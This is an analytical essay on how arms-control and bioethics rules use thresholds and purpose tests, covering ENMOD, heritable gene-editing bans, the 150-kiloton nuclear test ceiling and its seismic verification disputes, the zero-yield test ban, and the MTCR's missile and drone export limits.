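ENMOD's conditions still leave gaps. Hostile weather modification stays legal if its effects are small, brief and mild, and nobody can be sure how large or lasting the effects will be until they have happened. The treaty also covers only the manipulation of natural processes, however harmful the result. In 1991 retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait, which burned for months and blackened the sky over a large area. Iraq had signed ENMOD but not ratified it. Even if it had, the treaty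 might not have applied, because lighting an oil well is arguably not a manipulation of a natural process.

No state has formally accused another of breaking ENMOD. This is weak evidence of restraint, because nobody is known to have had a reliable way to use storms or earthquakes as weapons. The laser ban has also held, which is somewhat stronger evidence because the weapons it forbids were close to entering service.

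### Heritable gene editing

In medicine, lawmakers have drawn a similar line between two uses of gene editing. Doctors can edit a patient's body cells, and the patient's children will not inherit the change. In 2023 British and American regulators approved the first treatment to use the editing tool CRISPR. The treatment alters the blood-forming cells of people with sickle cell disease. If someone edits an embryo, an egg or a sperm cell, the resulting child may pass the change on to later generations.

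Much of the laboratory work on editing human embryos is legal, but many countries prohibit using the same tool to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. British scientists, for example, may edit human embryos under licence if they stop within 14 days, but nobody may start a pregnancy with one. A 2020 survey of national policies by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found 75 countries that prohibited such pregnancies, five of them with possible exceptions, and none that expressly allowed them.

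In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from edited embryos. He had tried to protect the girls from HIV, which their father carried, by disabling a gene called CCR5, although doctors already had safer ways to prevent infection from the father. The edits did not reproduce the natural variant known to protect against HIV, and some of the girls' cells may not have been edited. A third child was born in 2019. Chinese guidelines had forbidden the procedure since 2003 but carried no clear penalty, and investigators found that He had used a forged ethics approval. A court sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime.

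The breach led to calls for a firmer limit. In March 2019 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including two of CRISPR's pioneers, proposed a global moratorium on heritable editing in *Nature*. Paul Berg, who had led the call to pause some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, was among them. Countries would forbid heritable editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years, and then allow particular uses only after public notice and debate. The moratorium would not cover research that does not lead to a pregnancy, or the treatment of body cells.

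In May 2025 three organisations that represent researchers and companies in cell and gene therapy asked for a ten-year moratorium. Their members have a commercial reason to support it as well as an ethical one, because a scandal over edited babies could easily damage public trust in treatments for patients. These organisations would have opposed a ban on all gene editing, but a narrow ban can win support from people with a stake in the uses it permits.

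In 2025 at least two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, announced plans to develop embryo editing to prevent inherited disease. Preventive raised about $30 million and said it would not try to create a child unless research showed that the method was safe. The main obstacle in the United States is a clause in the annual spending law that stops regulators from considering applications for trials of embryo editing. The clause was first passed in 2015 and lapses if Congress stops renewing it. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Preventive had looked at places where embryo editing would be legal, including the United Arab Emirates.

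The strongest argument against a permanent ban concerns couples who cannot have a healthy child of their own without editing, for example because both parents have the same recessive disease. Such couples are rare, and most people at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already have several embryos tested and choose an unaffected one. Most families would therefore lose little under a ban, and the risk of an error that children could inherit is harder to justify.

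Britain has moved the line a little by defining "genetic modification" narrowly. In 2015 it legalised a technique that replaces faulty mitochondria, cell structures that carry a small amount of their own DNA, with a donor's. The government had said that this was not genetic modification, a term it kept for changes to the DNA in the cell's nucleus. The technique may well be justified, but girls born this way can pass the donor's DNA to their children, so a rule against heritable changes would have covered it. Doctors in Newcastle reported the first eight births in July 2025.

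So far the restraint has held fairly well. The only publicly confirmed births from edited embryos are the three in China, and the reaction to them led to stricter rules. But until recently, few people with money were trying to have babies born from edited embryos.

### When outsiders can see a purpose

The quantity of a material sometimes reveals its purpose. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors learned that in 1988 Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, which laboratories use to culture bacteria. Its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. Iraq could not account for the difference, and in July 1995 it admitted that it had produced germs for weapons. Judging purpose by "types and quantities" worked very well here, but only because the Security Council had given the inspectors sweeping powers over a defeated country.

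Small amounts of a chemical are much weaker evidence of what it is for. A state that wants to poison one person needs no stockpile, and a laboratory could hold a little epibatidine for legitimate research. Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny* notes that under the chemical treaty, whether a substance is banned depends on whether someone made it to kill. In such cases outsiders usually learn the purpose only after someone has been poisoned.

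A forbidden use is easier to detect when it needs customers. A company selling edited embryos would have to tell prospective parents what it offers, and investors would want to know too. Even He Jiankui's project appeared in a public register of clinical trials, where reporters found it just before the announcement. A single clinic that kept quiet could be much harder to catch, because nobody can recognise an edited child by sight.

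Defensive work is the hardest to judge from outside because it can require making the weapon. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, without live germs, to learn how well it would work. American officials had disagreed about whether the Biological Weapons Convention allowed it. If officials who can read a project's files can't agree on its purpose, a rival government is unlikely to be able to judge it. The negotiators of the treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions faced the same difficulty and also limited the size of the explosions.

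Good compliance requires a well-drafted purpose clause, but parties also need access to records and sites, and insiders who report a breach need some protection. Without that access and protection, a state cannot prove that it is obeying the rule, and a breach may go undetected until the state uses what it has made.

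## Limits on the size of nuclear tests

If outsiders can measure an explosion, they can check whether it exceeded a size limit without knowing its purpose. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to such a limit in 1974 in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground weapon tests at 150 kilotons. They had banned tests in all other environments in 1963. Edward Ifft, who was deputy to the chief American negotiator in 1974, recalls in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that President Kennedy settled for that partial ban because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, resisted the inspections that a total ban seemed to need.

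The 1963 treaty banned tests of any size in the air or the sea, so nobody had to estimate their yield. The 1974 ceiling made a test's legality depend on its yield, which outsiders could only infer.

### How the ceiling reached 150 kilotons

By 1974 the Soviet Union was pressing for a total ban on nuclear tests and the United States was resisting one. In March the American Secretary of State, Henry Kissinger, and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, agreed to look for a ceiling on their size instead. Two of Kissinger's advisers, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, called such a treaty "essentially a cosmetic agreement with little real significance" in *Threshold Test Ban and Your Moscow Trip*. They warned that a ceiling equivalent to about 140 kilotons in hard rock would be an international joke unless the two countries also promised to lower it. The final ceiling was slightly higher and was never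 lowered.

The negotiators could have limited seismic magnitude, which foreign stations measure directly. In June 1974 the Department of Defense and Atomic Energy Commission suggested a limit of magnitude 5.8, with an annual quota of five tests (*DoD and AEC Position on Threshold Test Ban*). But explosions of very different yields can produce the same magnitude. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt estimated that a limit of 4.5 would allow about 5 kilotons in hard rock and 50 in soft rock. A magnitude limit would also give countries a reason to muffle their tests. A limit on yield was closer to what the negotiators cared about, but each side had to estimate the other's yields from seismic measurements.

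The proposed limit rose quickly. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency recommended 75 kilotons. President Nixon proposed 100 at the Moscow summit that summer. Overnight, Kissinger learned that the Secretary of Defense, James Schlesinger, insisted on at least 150, and he raised the American offer before the Soviets had answered it. (In other recollections, the American military started at 600 and Kissinger talked the figure down.) According to the American minutes (Office of the Historian, *Memorandum of Conversation*), the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained that without a total ban the public would think the arms race was continuing. He then accepted 150 and called it a big concession. He and Nixon signed the treaty on July 3, 1974.

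A limit of 150 kilotons restricted the American programme little, because larger tests were already difficult to hold. Large explosions in Nevada were damaging buildings in Las Vegas, and the alternative site, an Alaskan island, had caused a public uproar. American officials assumed that the Soviet Union, by contrast, could go on using its Arctic site at Novaya Zemlya, where they thought it had tested underground up to about 3,000 kilotons. The limit's small effect on American testing explains the choice better than verification does, since foreign seismic stations could have monitored any of the three figures.

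### Two years to finish the large tests

The limit did not take effect until March 31, 1976, because the United States had insisted on a delay. Kissinger (1974), in *National Security Decision Memorandum 256*, passed on Nixon's order that the weapons agencies plan to complete "all essential testing" above 100 kilotons before the limit took effect. Before then, the United States tested prototypes with two to seven times the permitted yield. The director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory told the Senate in 1987 that these tests had produced enough data to certify the warheads for the MX and Trident II missiles and a new bomb, the B83. He assumed that the Soviets had done the same.

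Ifft still considers the ceiling a real constraint. He counts at least 24 Soviet tests above 150 kilotons between 1972 and 1976, and about a dozen American ones. Some of those tests were part of the rush before the deadline, so the count probably overstates how many large tests the treaty prevented.

The treaty's opponents offer a better argument for Ifft's view. In *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), the conservative Heritage Foundation complained that the United States had to put older designs into the MX and Trident II because it could not test newer ones at full yield. If so, the ceiling did hold back the refinement of large warheads. But large warheads were also becoming less important because missiles were more accurate, and designers were getting better at predicting full yield from smaller tests.

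The ceiling on the size of tests ended underground megaton explosions but did much less to slow the arms race. Between 1976 and 1990 the United States carried out about 220 underground tests and the Soviet Union about 278. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, concluded that the treaties had not prevented either country from developing new types of warhead.

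### Peaceful explosions and slight breaches

The risk that a country would disguise a weapon test as engineering was real, because Soviet engineers wanted to dig canals with nuclear explosives. One plan would have diverted north-flowing water towards the Volga. At the 1974 summit, according to minutes published by the Office of the Historian, Gromyko offered to let American observers attend such explosions. Kissinger asked what they would be allowed to see, and whether the Soviet Union would be free to go ahead if the two countries never agreed on that. Gromyko said it would. Kissinger also suggested that each country supply the device that the other would explode, which would have removed most of the temptation to cheat, but he rightly expected the Soviets to refuse.

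Late one night, Ifft and an American colleague agreed with the Soviet diplomat Roland Timerbaev to recommend a separate treaty on peaceful explosions, and both governments accepted. The treaty took until May 1976 to finish. The main obstacle, according to an American memo in the Office of the Historian's *Threshold Test Ban/PNE Negotiations*, was Soviet interest in single digging explosions above 150 kilotons. The final text made no exception for them.

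Together, the two treaties classified explosions by location, so nobody had to judge intent. Any explosion inside a declared weapon test site counted as a weapon test, and any explosion elsewhere counted as peaceful. A country could still learn something about weapons from an explosion in a canal bed, but calling it peaceful did not allow the country to make it bigger. In practice, the treaty on peaceful explosions restrained little. The United States had set off its last peaceful explosion in 1973, and the Soviet programme ended in 1988 after 124 explosions.

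Designers cannot predict yields exactly, so a country trying to obey the ceiling could still exceed it. In October 1974 the American ambassador in Moscow, Walter Stoessel, reached an oral understanding with the Soviets about "slight" breaches. Fred Iklé, the head of the American arms control agency, did not hear of it until 1976. Iklé (1976), in *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, called the understanding "too loose" and asked for tighter criteria and a formal Soviet commitment.

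The White House kept the allowance for one or two slight, unintended breaches a year. In *Threshold Test Ban Treaty Oral Understanding*, Brent Scowcroft, the president's national security adviser, instructed that these would not count as a violation, though either side could ask for consultations about them. He also told Stoessel not to say how large a slight breach could be.

The same memo confirmed that the United States would test at *design* yields of up to 150 kilotons. If actual yields are as likely to be above the design figure as below it, a device designed for exactly 150 kilotons will exceed the limit about half the time. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt had predicted that the Soviets would test up to the limit while the Americans stayed cautiously below it, but American policy also allowed testing up to the limit.

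### From ground motion to kilotons

Both countries relied mainly on seismic stations outside the other's territory. Van der Vink and Paine describe how analysts turned a recording into a yield:

1. They found the P wave, the compression wave that usually reaches a station first, and measured its largest swing in the first few seconds (*A*, in nanometres) and the duration of one cycle (*T*, in seconds).
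2. They calculated a magnitude, *m* = log(*A*/*T*) + *C*, where *C* corrects for the distance the wave has travelled.
3. They averaged the magnitudes from many stations.
4. They solved *m* = *a* + *b* log *q* + bias for *q*, the yield in kilotons. The constants *a* and *b* came from past explosions of known yield, and the bias term allowed for differences in the rock beneath each test site.

Because the scale is logarithmic, a small error in magnitude produces a large error in yield. The United States kept its values of *a* and *b* secret, but published estimates of *b* are close to 0.75. If *b* is 0.75, overstating the magnitude by 0.23 doubles the estimated yield.

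The bias term caused most of the trouble. The rock deep beneath the Nevada test site is unusually hot and absorbs much of a seismic wave's energy. The main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that absorbs little of it. The American formula came from tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, where the rock has similar properties. Without a correction, the formula made Soviet tests in Kazakhstan look much larger than they were.

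American scientists had good evidence before the treaty existed that the Nevada formula overestimates yields where the rock transmits seismic waves well. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device called LONGSHOT in such rock in Alaska. The formula gave 300 kilotons, or 3.75 times the announced yield.

The negotiators had arranged for each country to give the other geological data and the yields of two past tests from each distinct testing area, so that analysts could calibrate the formula. But the exchange depended on ratification, which the US Senate withheld partly because senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately. The countries observed the ceiling for twelve years before exchanging the data in June 1988. The Heritage Foundation objected that the Soviets could supply false yields. The objection was reasonable because the original treaty gave neither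 side an independent way to check the figures.

### What a factor of two means

Bias shifts every estimate from a site in the same direction. Estimates also scatter at random, and a better bias correction does not reduce that scatter. When the treaty was new, officials described the total uncertainty as a "factor of two". For an explosion of exactly 150 kilotons, this means 95% of estimates would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. More than half would fall between 118 and 190, and about one in 40 would reach 300 or more.

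Analysts can reduce the random part of the error by also using surface waves and the Lg waves that travel within the upper crust. If each method has an uncertainty factor of *K* and their errors are independent, combining *Z* methods gives a factor of *K* raised to the power 1/√*Z*. When *K* is 2, two methods give a factor of about 1.6 and three give about 1.5.

| Methods combined | Uncertainty factor | Where 95% of estimates fall for a 150-kiloton test |
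|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 75 to 300 kilotons |
| 2 | 1.6 | 92 to 245 kilotons |
| 3 | 1.5 | 101 to 224 kilotons |

Officials kept quoting an uncertainty factor of two because the government had not formally adopted the combined method. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that most seismologists thought they could achieve a factor of 1.5 for Soviet tests near the limit. It expected calibration to bring the factor close to the 1.3 that seismologists already achieved in Nevada.

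In 1987 a Defense Department witness told Congress that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of being estimated at 150 or below, and the same chance of being estimated above 600. A government planning to cheat could not control whether the error made its test look smaller or larger.

Smaller violations would have been easier to hide. If yield estimates are uncertain by a factor of two, a 200-kiloton test has about a one-in-five chance of registering below 150 kilotons, but the chance that five such tests would all do so is less than one in 2,000. A single reading above 150 is weak evidence of a violation, because a permitted test at the limit also reads high about half the time. Analysts can average out the random error over a long series of tests, but not the bias. Judging whether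 the Soviets had cheated therefore depended largely on understanding the geology of Kazakhstan.

### The charges against the Soviet Union

After the two countries began observing the ceiling in 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring service reported Soviet tests well above it. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviets rejected the claims. In 1977 the service's scientific panel agreed that the formula needed a bias correction, but it recommended one only about half as large as the seismic data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating a Soviet test. The smaller correction made legal tests more likely to look illegal, and from 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

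The Heritage Foundation argued that the Soviets had tested above the 150-kiloton limit, and it tried to show this without settling the dispute about geology. Waves from two explosions at the same site pass through the same rock, so analysts can compare the explosions without knowing their absolute yields. At the main site in Kazakhstan, the tests after 1978 looked about twice as large as those of 1976 to 1978. If the earlier tests were near the limit, the later ones were near 300 kilotons. The later tests could be legal only if the Soviets had spent almost three years testing at less than half the limit, which Heritage found incredible. It added that new Soviet missiles carried warheads in the megaton range, which gave the Soviets a motive to test above the limit.

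This is a good argument that yields increased, but not that the Soviets violated the treaty. Heritage reported that the 1977 correction had roughly halved the estimates. If that correction was only half of what it should have been, as van der Vink and Paine maintain, the full correction would halve them again. Tests estimated at 300 kilotons would come down to about 150, and the earlier ones to about 75. Cautious testing in the first years of a new treaty is less strange than Heritage supposed, particularly if the Soviets had finished their large tests before 1976.

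The Office of Technology Assessment found that about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests had central yield estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. About as many American tests had estimates above the limit when analysts used the same methods. The estimates for both countries were all within the scatter expected if no test had exceeded the limit. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, likewise attributed the charges of cheating to a failure to account for the difference between the test sites.

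These findings are not all independent. Gregory van der Vink directed the congressional study, and his co-author Christopher Paine worked for an environmental group that favoured a test ban. The Livermore laboratory, which was among the first to run the statistics, also concluded that the Soviets appeared to be observing a limit consistent with 150 kilotons. Its conclusion deserves more weight because Livermore designed nuclear weapons, and the weapons laboratories had been leading opponents of further limits on testing. British seismologists had long given lower estimates than the Americans, and according to Ifft the experts eventually accepted the British figures as more accurate.

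Between 1976 and early 1985 the United States sent 13 inquiries about possible Soviet breaches, and the Soviet Union sent eight about American tests. Ifft writes that he still does not know whether the Soviets ever exceeded the limit, or how often the United States did so by accident. Repeated tests at twice the limit are very unlikely to have happened, but nobody can rule out that either country occasionally exceeded it slightly.

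### The 1988 joint experiment

President Reagan's administration wanted to measure yields at the test site, with a method called CORRTEX. Technicians drilled a second hole about ten metres from the explosive and lowered a cable into it. As the shock wave spread, it crushed the cable, and instruments recorded how quickly the cable shortened. Analysts worked out the yield from the speed of the shock and the properties of the rock.

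The administration put the uncertainty of CORRTEX estimates at a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons. That accuracy depended on careful placement, because a one-metre error in the distance between the explosive and the cable could change the estimate by about 50 kilotons. CORRTEX also could not measure secret tests, because someone had to drill a hole beforehand. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 1988 that some officials saw this as an advantage, because time spent on CORRTEX would delay a total ban.

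On August 17, 1988, Soviet scientists went to Nevada to watch the Americans use CORRTEX on an American test. According to the *Washington Post*, CORRTEX gave readings of around 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic stations, using the method that American officials distrusted, had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet side of the experiment, later said the yield had actually been 180 kilotons.

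The State Department said the test complied with the treaty, and the American negotiator said neither side had a problem with it. They were probably right, because even if the yield was 140 kilotons, readings of 155 to 163 were within the method's stated error. But the United States had for years treated similar readings of Soviet tests as evidence of cheating.

New protocols allowed each country to use CORRTEX on the other's tests above 50 kilotons and to inspect the sites of tests above 35 kilotons. The treaty entered into force on December 11, 1990. The Soviet Union had carried out its last test on October 24, so the United States never used its new rights on a Soviet test.

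### Is zero a threshold?

By then many people in Washington wanted a much lower limit. In 1986 and 1987 the House of Representatives voted to stop funding tests above one kiloton if the Soviets did the same and accepted seismic stations on their territory. The proposal did not become law, but its limit had a better technical basis than 150 kilotons, a yield at which nothing in particular changes in a warhead. *A Low-Threshold Nuclear Test Ban* (von Hippel, Feiveson and Paine, 1987) explains that modern warheads "boost" their first stage with a small amount of hydrogen gas, which fuses and speeds up the chain reaction. It estimates that a practical design must release about 0.4 kilotons before boosting begins. A limit near one kiloton would therefore have made it hard to develop new boosted weapons.

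The difficulty was monitoring small tests. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that stations outside the testing country could reliably monitor tests above 10 kilotons. For tests between about 1 or 2 kilotons and 10, monitors would need stations inside the country and rules about large industrial blasts, because a tester could muffle an explosion in a big underground cavity. Below that range, monitors could not be confident of telling a muffled test from a small earthquake or a mining blast.

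The 1963 ban had mostly avoided such problems, but some underground tests leaked radioactive debris. The Heritage Foundation counted Soviet leaks as violations, while Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, spoke of stretching the agreement. The dispute concerned the only part of the treaty that depended on detecting small amounts of debris.

The negotiators of the 1996 ban also considered permitting small explosions before they chose a limit of zero. The nuclear powers had proposed limits ranging from about two kilograms of TNT equivalent, the early American preference, to a hundred tonnes or more. France and the United States both backed zero in August 1995. China wanted an exception for peaceful explosions but dropped this demand in June 1996, so the negotiators avoided the problem that Kissinger and Gromyko had argued over.

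Even this ban has a threshold, which the nuclear powers agreed to set at a self-sustaining chain reaction rather than at a yield in kilotons. The ban prohibits any experiment that produces such a reaction, however little energy it releases. The physical distinction is clear enough, but distant instruments cannot detect it.

Accusations of very small tests have therefore relied heavily on secret intelligence. In May 2019 Robert Ashley, the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, said that Russia was probably not keeping to the zero-yield standard. When questioned afterwards, he spoke of Russia's capability to carry out such tests. The agency then stated that Russia had conducted tests with a nuclear yield. Russia denied this, and the United States published no data that outsiders could check. In 2020 the State Department raised concerns about activity at China's Lop Nur site, including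 its use of chambers built to contain explosions. In February 2026 the United States made an accusation about an event at Lop Nur, and this time seismologists had a signal to examine.

Whether the 1996 ban permitted the tests that President Trump ordered in October 2025 depended on what "test" meant. Within days his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned tests were "noncritical" explosions, which the ban permits.

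A total ban avoids one fault of the 150-kiloton ceiling. Under the ceiling, both countries legally set off large explosions close to the limit, so random measurement error was bound to make some look like violations. A country that obeys a total ban sets off no nuclear explosions to mismeasure, so false alarms come from earthquakes and industrial blasts instead.

A country that cheats can still try to stay below what monitors can detect. A test equivalent to a few kilograms of TNT would be far too small for boosting, but muffling could hide much larger tests. If the Lop Nur event was a muffled explosion, NORSAR's highest estimates put its yield above the 0.4 kilotons that von Hippel and colleagues thought necessary for boosting.

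## Range and payload limits on missile exports

The same rocket flies farther with a lighter warhead, so governments that wanted to limit missile exports in the 1980s had to limit both range and payload. They chose 300 kilometres and 500 kilograms. A limit on nuclear explosions needs only one number, the size of the explosion, although that can be hard to measure from abroad.

### A guideline with two numbers

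Seven industrial democracies, including the United States, Britain, Japan and West Germany, announced the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in April 1987. Its members, now 35, agree on a list of goods, and each applies it through its own export laws. The regime is not a treaty and has no inspectors or penalties of its own. *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*, from the Arms Control Association, notes that no member can veto another's exports. But if one member has refused to sell an item, the others are supposed to refuse too, so that none profits from another's restraint.

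Category I of the list covers complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, along with major parts such as rocket stages. It includes rockets for launching satellites, because they could launch warheads instead. Members promise "a strong presumption to deny" Category I exports, whatever the buyer wants them for. They may approve these exports on rare occasions, but they may never export a factory for making Category I missiles. Category II contains engines, propellants, navigation equipment and materials, most of which have other uses, and members decide on those exports case by case. The regime does not cover crewed aircraft, although a fighter-bomber can also deliver a nuclear weapon.

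Both limits come from a Pentagon working group that met in June 1983. Tom Karako's CSIS essay *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* quotes the American negotiator Richard Speier on how the group chose them. A specialist at the Livermore weapons laboratory estimated that the lightest nuclear payload likely to come from the countries of concern would weigh 450 to 1,000 kilograms, and the group chose a figure near the bottom of that range. The group based the distance on a map of Korea, the most compact region where it expected such missiles to spread. A missile based well behind the front line there needed to fly about 300 kilometres to hit targets well beyond it.

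The payload limit therefore stood in for the weight of a country's first atomic bomb. American and Soviet designers had built much lighter warheads decades earlier, and a country that learned to do the same could deliver them with missiles below the limit.

### One missile, several descriptions

A missile's range depends on the mass of its payload, so neither figure means much alone. Suppose that a missile weighs 1,000 kilograms when empty and carries 1,950 kilograms of fuel, which leaves the engine as exhaust at 2,300 metres per second. Its final speed is *v* = 2,300 × ln(*M*/*m*), where *M* is its total mass at launch, including the payload, and *m* is its mass once the fuel has gone. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, its greatest range is *v*²/*g*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity.

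| Payload | Final speed | Greatest range |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 kg | 1,565 m/s | 250 km |
| 500 kg | 1,916 m/s | 374 km |
| 300 kg | 2,107 m/s | 453 km |

A missile that can carry 500 kilograms well past 300 kilometres can also fly 250 kilometres or carry 300 kilograms. Its manufacturer could truthfully sell it under either description. The first would put it below the 300-kilometre range limit, and the second would put it below the 500-kilogram payload limit.

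MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) covers any system "capable of" exceeding both the range and payload limits, and it requires governments to consider the trade-off between the two. Range means the greatest distance the system could fly with full tanks on the best trajectory, regardless of any restrictions its operators impose. For drones, it means the one-way distance. Payload includes fuzes, decoys and removable supports as well as the explosive.

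These definitions can cover machines that nobody designed as missiles. Nautilus Institute's *South Korea’s Long Bow* (2012) describes a planned South Korean drone with 2,000 kilograms of fuel. Its owner could have replaced some of that fuel with a 500-kilogram warhead and still flown the drone more than 300 kilometres.

In the early 1990s, China disputed whether the limits covered its M-11 missile, which it advertised with a range of about 280 kilometres and a payload of about 800 kilograms. With a 500-kilogram payload, it would have flown more than 300 kilometres. The United States imposed sanctions in 1993 over M-11 transfers to Pakistan, and lifted them after China agreed in October 1994 that a missile should be judged by its inherent capability.

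Several later export missiles are just below the limits. Russia advertises its Iskander-E with a range of 280 kilometres and a payload of 480 kilograms, while its own army's version can fly up to about 500 kilometres. Turkey offers the Khan at 280 kilometres and 470 kilograms. Russia and India gave their BrahMos cruise missile a range of 290 kilometres, then tested a longer-range version within a year of India joining the regime in 2016.

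These figures are good evidence that makers design to the limit. BrahMos is the clearest case because its range increased soon after the limit began to matter less. The figures are weaker evidence of what the missiles can do. The Federation of American Scientists' *Other Rocket and UAV Systems*, a handbook chapter, warns that a system's capability may differ significantly from its maker's specifications. A brochure does not show whether the maker reduced the fuel or understated the range. Even a missile whose true range is 280 kilometres threatens nearly everything that a 300-kilometre one would.

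### Adding a purpose to the numbers

The 500-kilogram payload limit also left a gap for chemical and biological warheads. They have no minimum weight comparable to that of a crude atomic bomb, so a missile that carries much less than that limit can deliver them. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had designed such warheads for several kinds of missile.

*The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* (Spector 2018) describes how the members repaired the rule in 1992 and 1993. They extended its stated aim beyond nuclear weapons to chemical and biological ones. They applied the presumption of denial to missiles of any size if the exporting government judges that the buyer intends to use them to deliver any of these weapons. They also added Item 19, a Category II entry for missiles that can fly at least 300 kilometres with any payload.

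Under Item 19, governments must review sales that the payload limit would have let through, and the test of intended use gives them grounds to refuse. The presumption of denial applies to exports above both limits even if their purpose is peaceful, but to exports below them only if their purpose is forbidden. This test is weak because the government judging the buyer's intentions may also want the sale.

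### Successes with other causes

Diplomats commonly credit the regime with several successes. The Condor II missile project of Argentina, Egypt and Iraq ended in 1990. South Africa gave up its ballistic missile programme and a closely linked space rocket by 1994. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia eliminated their Category I missiles in the 1990s and early 2000s.

All of them had other causes. The Gulf War led to the elimination of Iraq's missile arsenal. South Africa was ending apartheid and had dismantled its nuclear weapons, and the eastern European countries wanted to join Western institutions after the Soviet collapse. Spector concedes that outside events helped in virtually every case, but argues that the regime let diplomats take advantage of them. This is plausible, especially where the United States would support a country's membership only if it gave up its Category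 I missiles. The applicant could tell from the numbers exactly which missiles it had to give up. It is harder to show that a country under such pressure would have kept them without the numbers.

The regime did much less to stop North Korea and Iran, which were not members. Both expanded their missile forces steadily, partly through secret cooperation and partly with technology from Chinese companies. China pledged to halt missile exports in 1992, 1994, 1998 and 2000, but leaks continued after each pledge. *North Korea's diversifying missile arsenal complicates South's defense* (Yi, 2026) reported in October 2026 that North Korea was testing missiles from land, from warships and, by its own account, from submarines.

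An export limit restricts only the suppliers that accept it, and a customer that learns to make missiles can become a supplier. CSIS notes that Iran and North Korea now provide missiles and drones to Russia, which is a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime.

### When a drone stops being a missile

The annex lists reconnaissance drones and target drones alongside cruise missiles because any of them could carry a warhead on a one-way flight. By the 2010s, however, many armed forces wanted large drones for surveillance and for strikes from which the aircraft would return. The presumption of denial made it hard for American companies to sell these drones.

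In 2017 the United States began asking the other members to relax the rule. The regime decides by consensus, and at a meeting in Auckland in October 2019 the members did not agree on an American proposal based mainly on speed. The Trump administration then acted alone in July 2020. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Change to the License Review Policy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) wrote the new policy into American trade rules. Drones that exceed both limits but cannot fly faster than 800 kilometres per hour would receive the case-by-case review used for Category II. Cruise missiles and fast combat drones would still face the presumption of denial.

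The speed limit was a proxy for the difference between a drone and a cruise missile. It works fairly well for today's weapons, but a slow aircraft can also carry a chemical weapon. The bureau therefore kept the presumption of denial for any drone meant to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, applying the test of purpose that members had added in 1993.

In September 2025 the second Trump administration went further and announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews fighter aircraft exports. Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, cites a Reuters report that this would allow the sale of more than 100 MQ-9 Reapers to Saudi Arabia. It is slightly puzzling that the sale needed a new policy, because the MQ-9 flies at under 500 kilometres per hour and already qualified for the 2020 exception. Karako attributes this to the State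 Department's procedures for applying the exception, which had added delays and conditions. If so, revising the numerical limit had not been enough to change how the department handled exports.

The 2025 decision is a clear case of reinterpretation, because the annex still places large reconnaissance drones in Category I and the members have not agreed to move them. American officials can reply that each government decides on its own licences and that a presumption of denial is not a ban. Both points are correct, but the presumption is fairly weak if one member can set it aside for a whole class of goods.

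The best argument for the change is that countries refused American drones can buy from other suppliers. Dent and Rumley (2025), in *How Washington’s Drone Policy Is Catching Up to Reality*, note that Jordan, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Iraq have all bought Chinese drones, often after American refusals. These countries got their drones anyway, and Washington lost the chance to attach conditions. Karako adds that Ukraine was flying Turkish Bayraktars instead of American drones in February 2022 because of the MTCR. This example is weaker, because the Bayraktar TB2 carries only about 150 kilograms, and a similar American drone would not have been in Category I.

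Opponents worry about the precedent. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) cites a 2018 warning from Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, that relaxing the rule for drones could legitimise relaxing it for missiles with conventional warheads. Karako's essay soon gave the warning some support by calling the 2025 decision "wholly insufficient" and urging a presumption of *approval* for long-range missile sales to close allies. RAND Corporation studies in 2014 and 2018 played down another worry, that a buyer could convert a large drone into a cruise missile.

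Much of the drone trade now involves aircraft too small for Category I. *Most U.S. drone shipments went to Ukraine while Iran’s went to Russia* (Udinmwen, 2026) cites data from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI showing that the United States and Iran accounted for 86% of military drone exports over the past few years. Most of these drones were probably small, since the United States was still withholding large drones from Ukraine in September 2025 and Iran's best-known model, the Shahed-136, has a warhead of roughly 50 kilograms. The Shahed can fly far more than 300 kilometres, so Item 19 would cover it if Iran belonged to the regime.

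China, which is also outside the regime, has been adjusting its own thresholds. Rules due to take effect on November 18, 2026 cover certain long-endurance drones and those with high-capacity equipment for spraying aerosols, and ease the procedures for some products now common in civilian life (Chen 2026, *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*).

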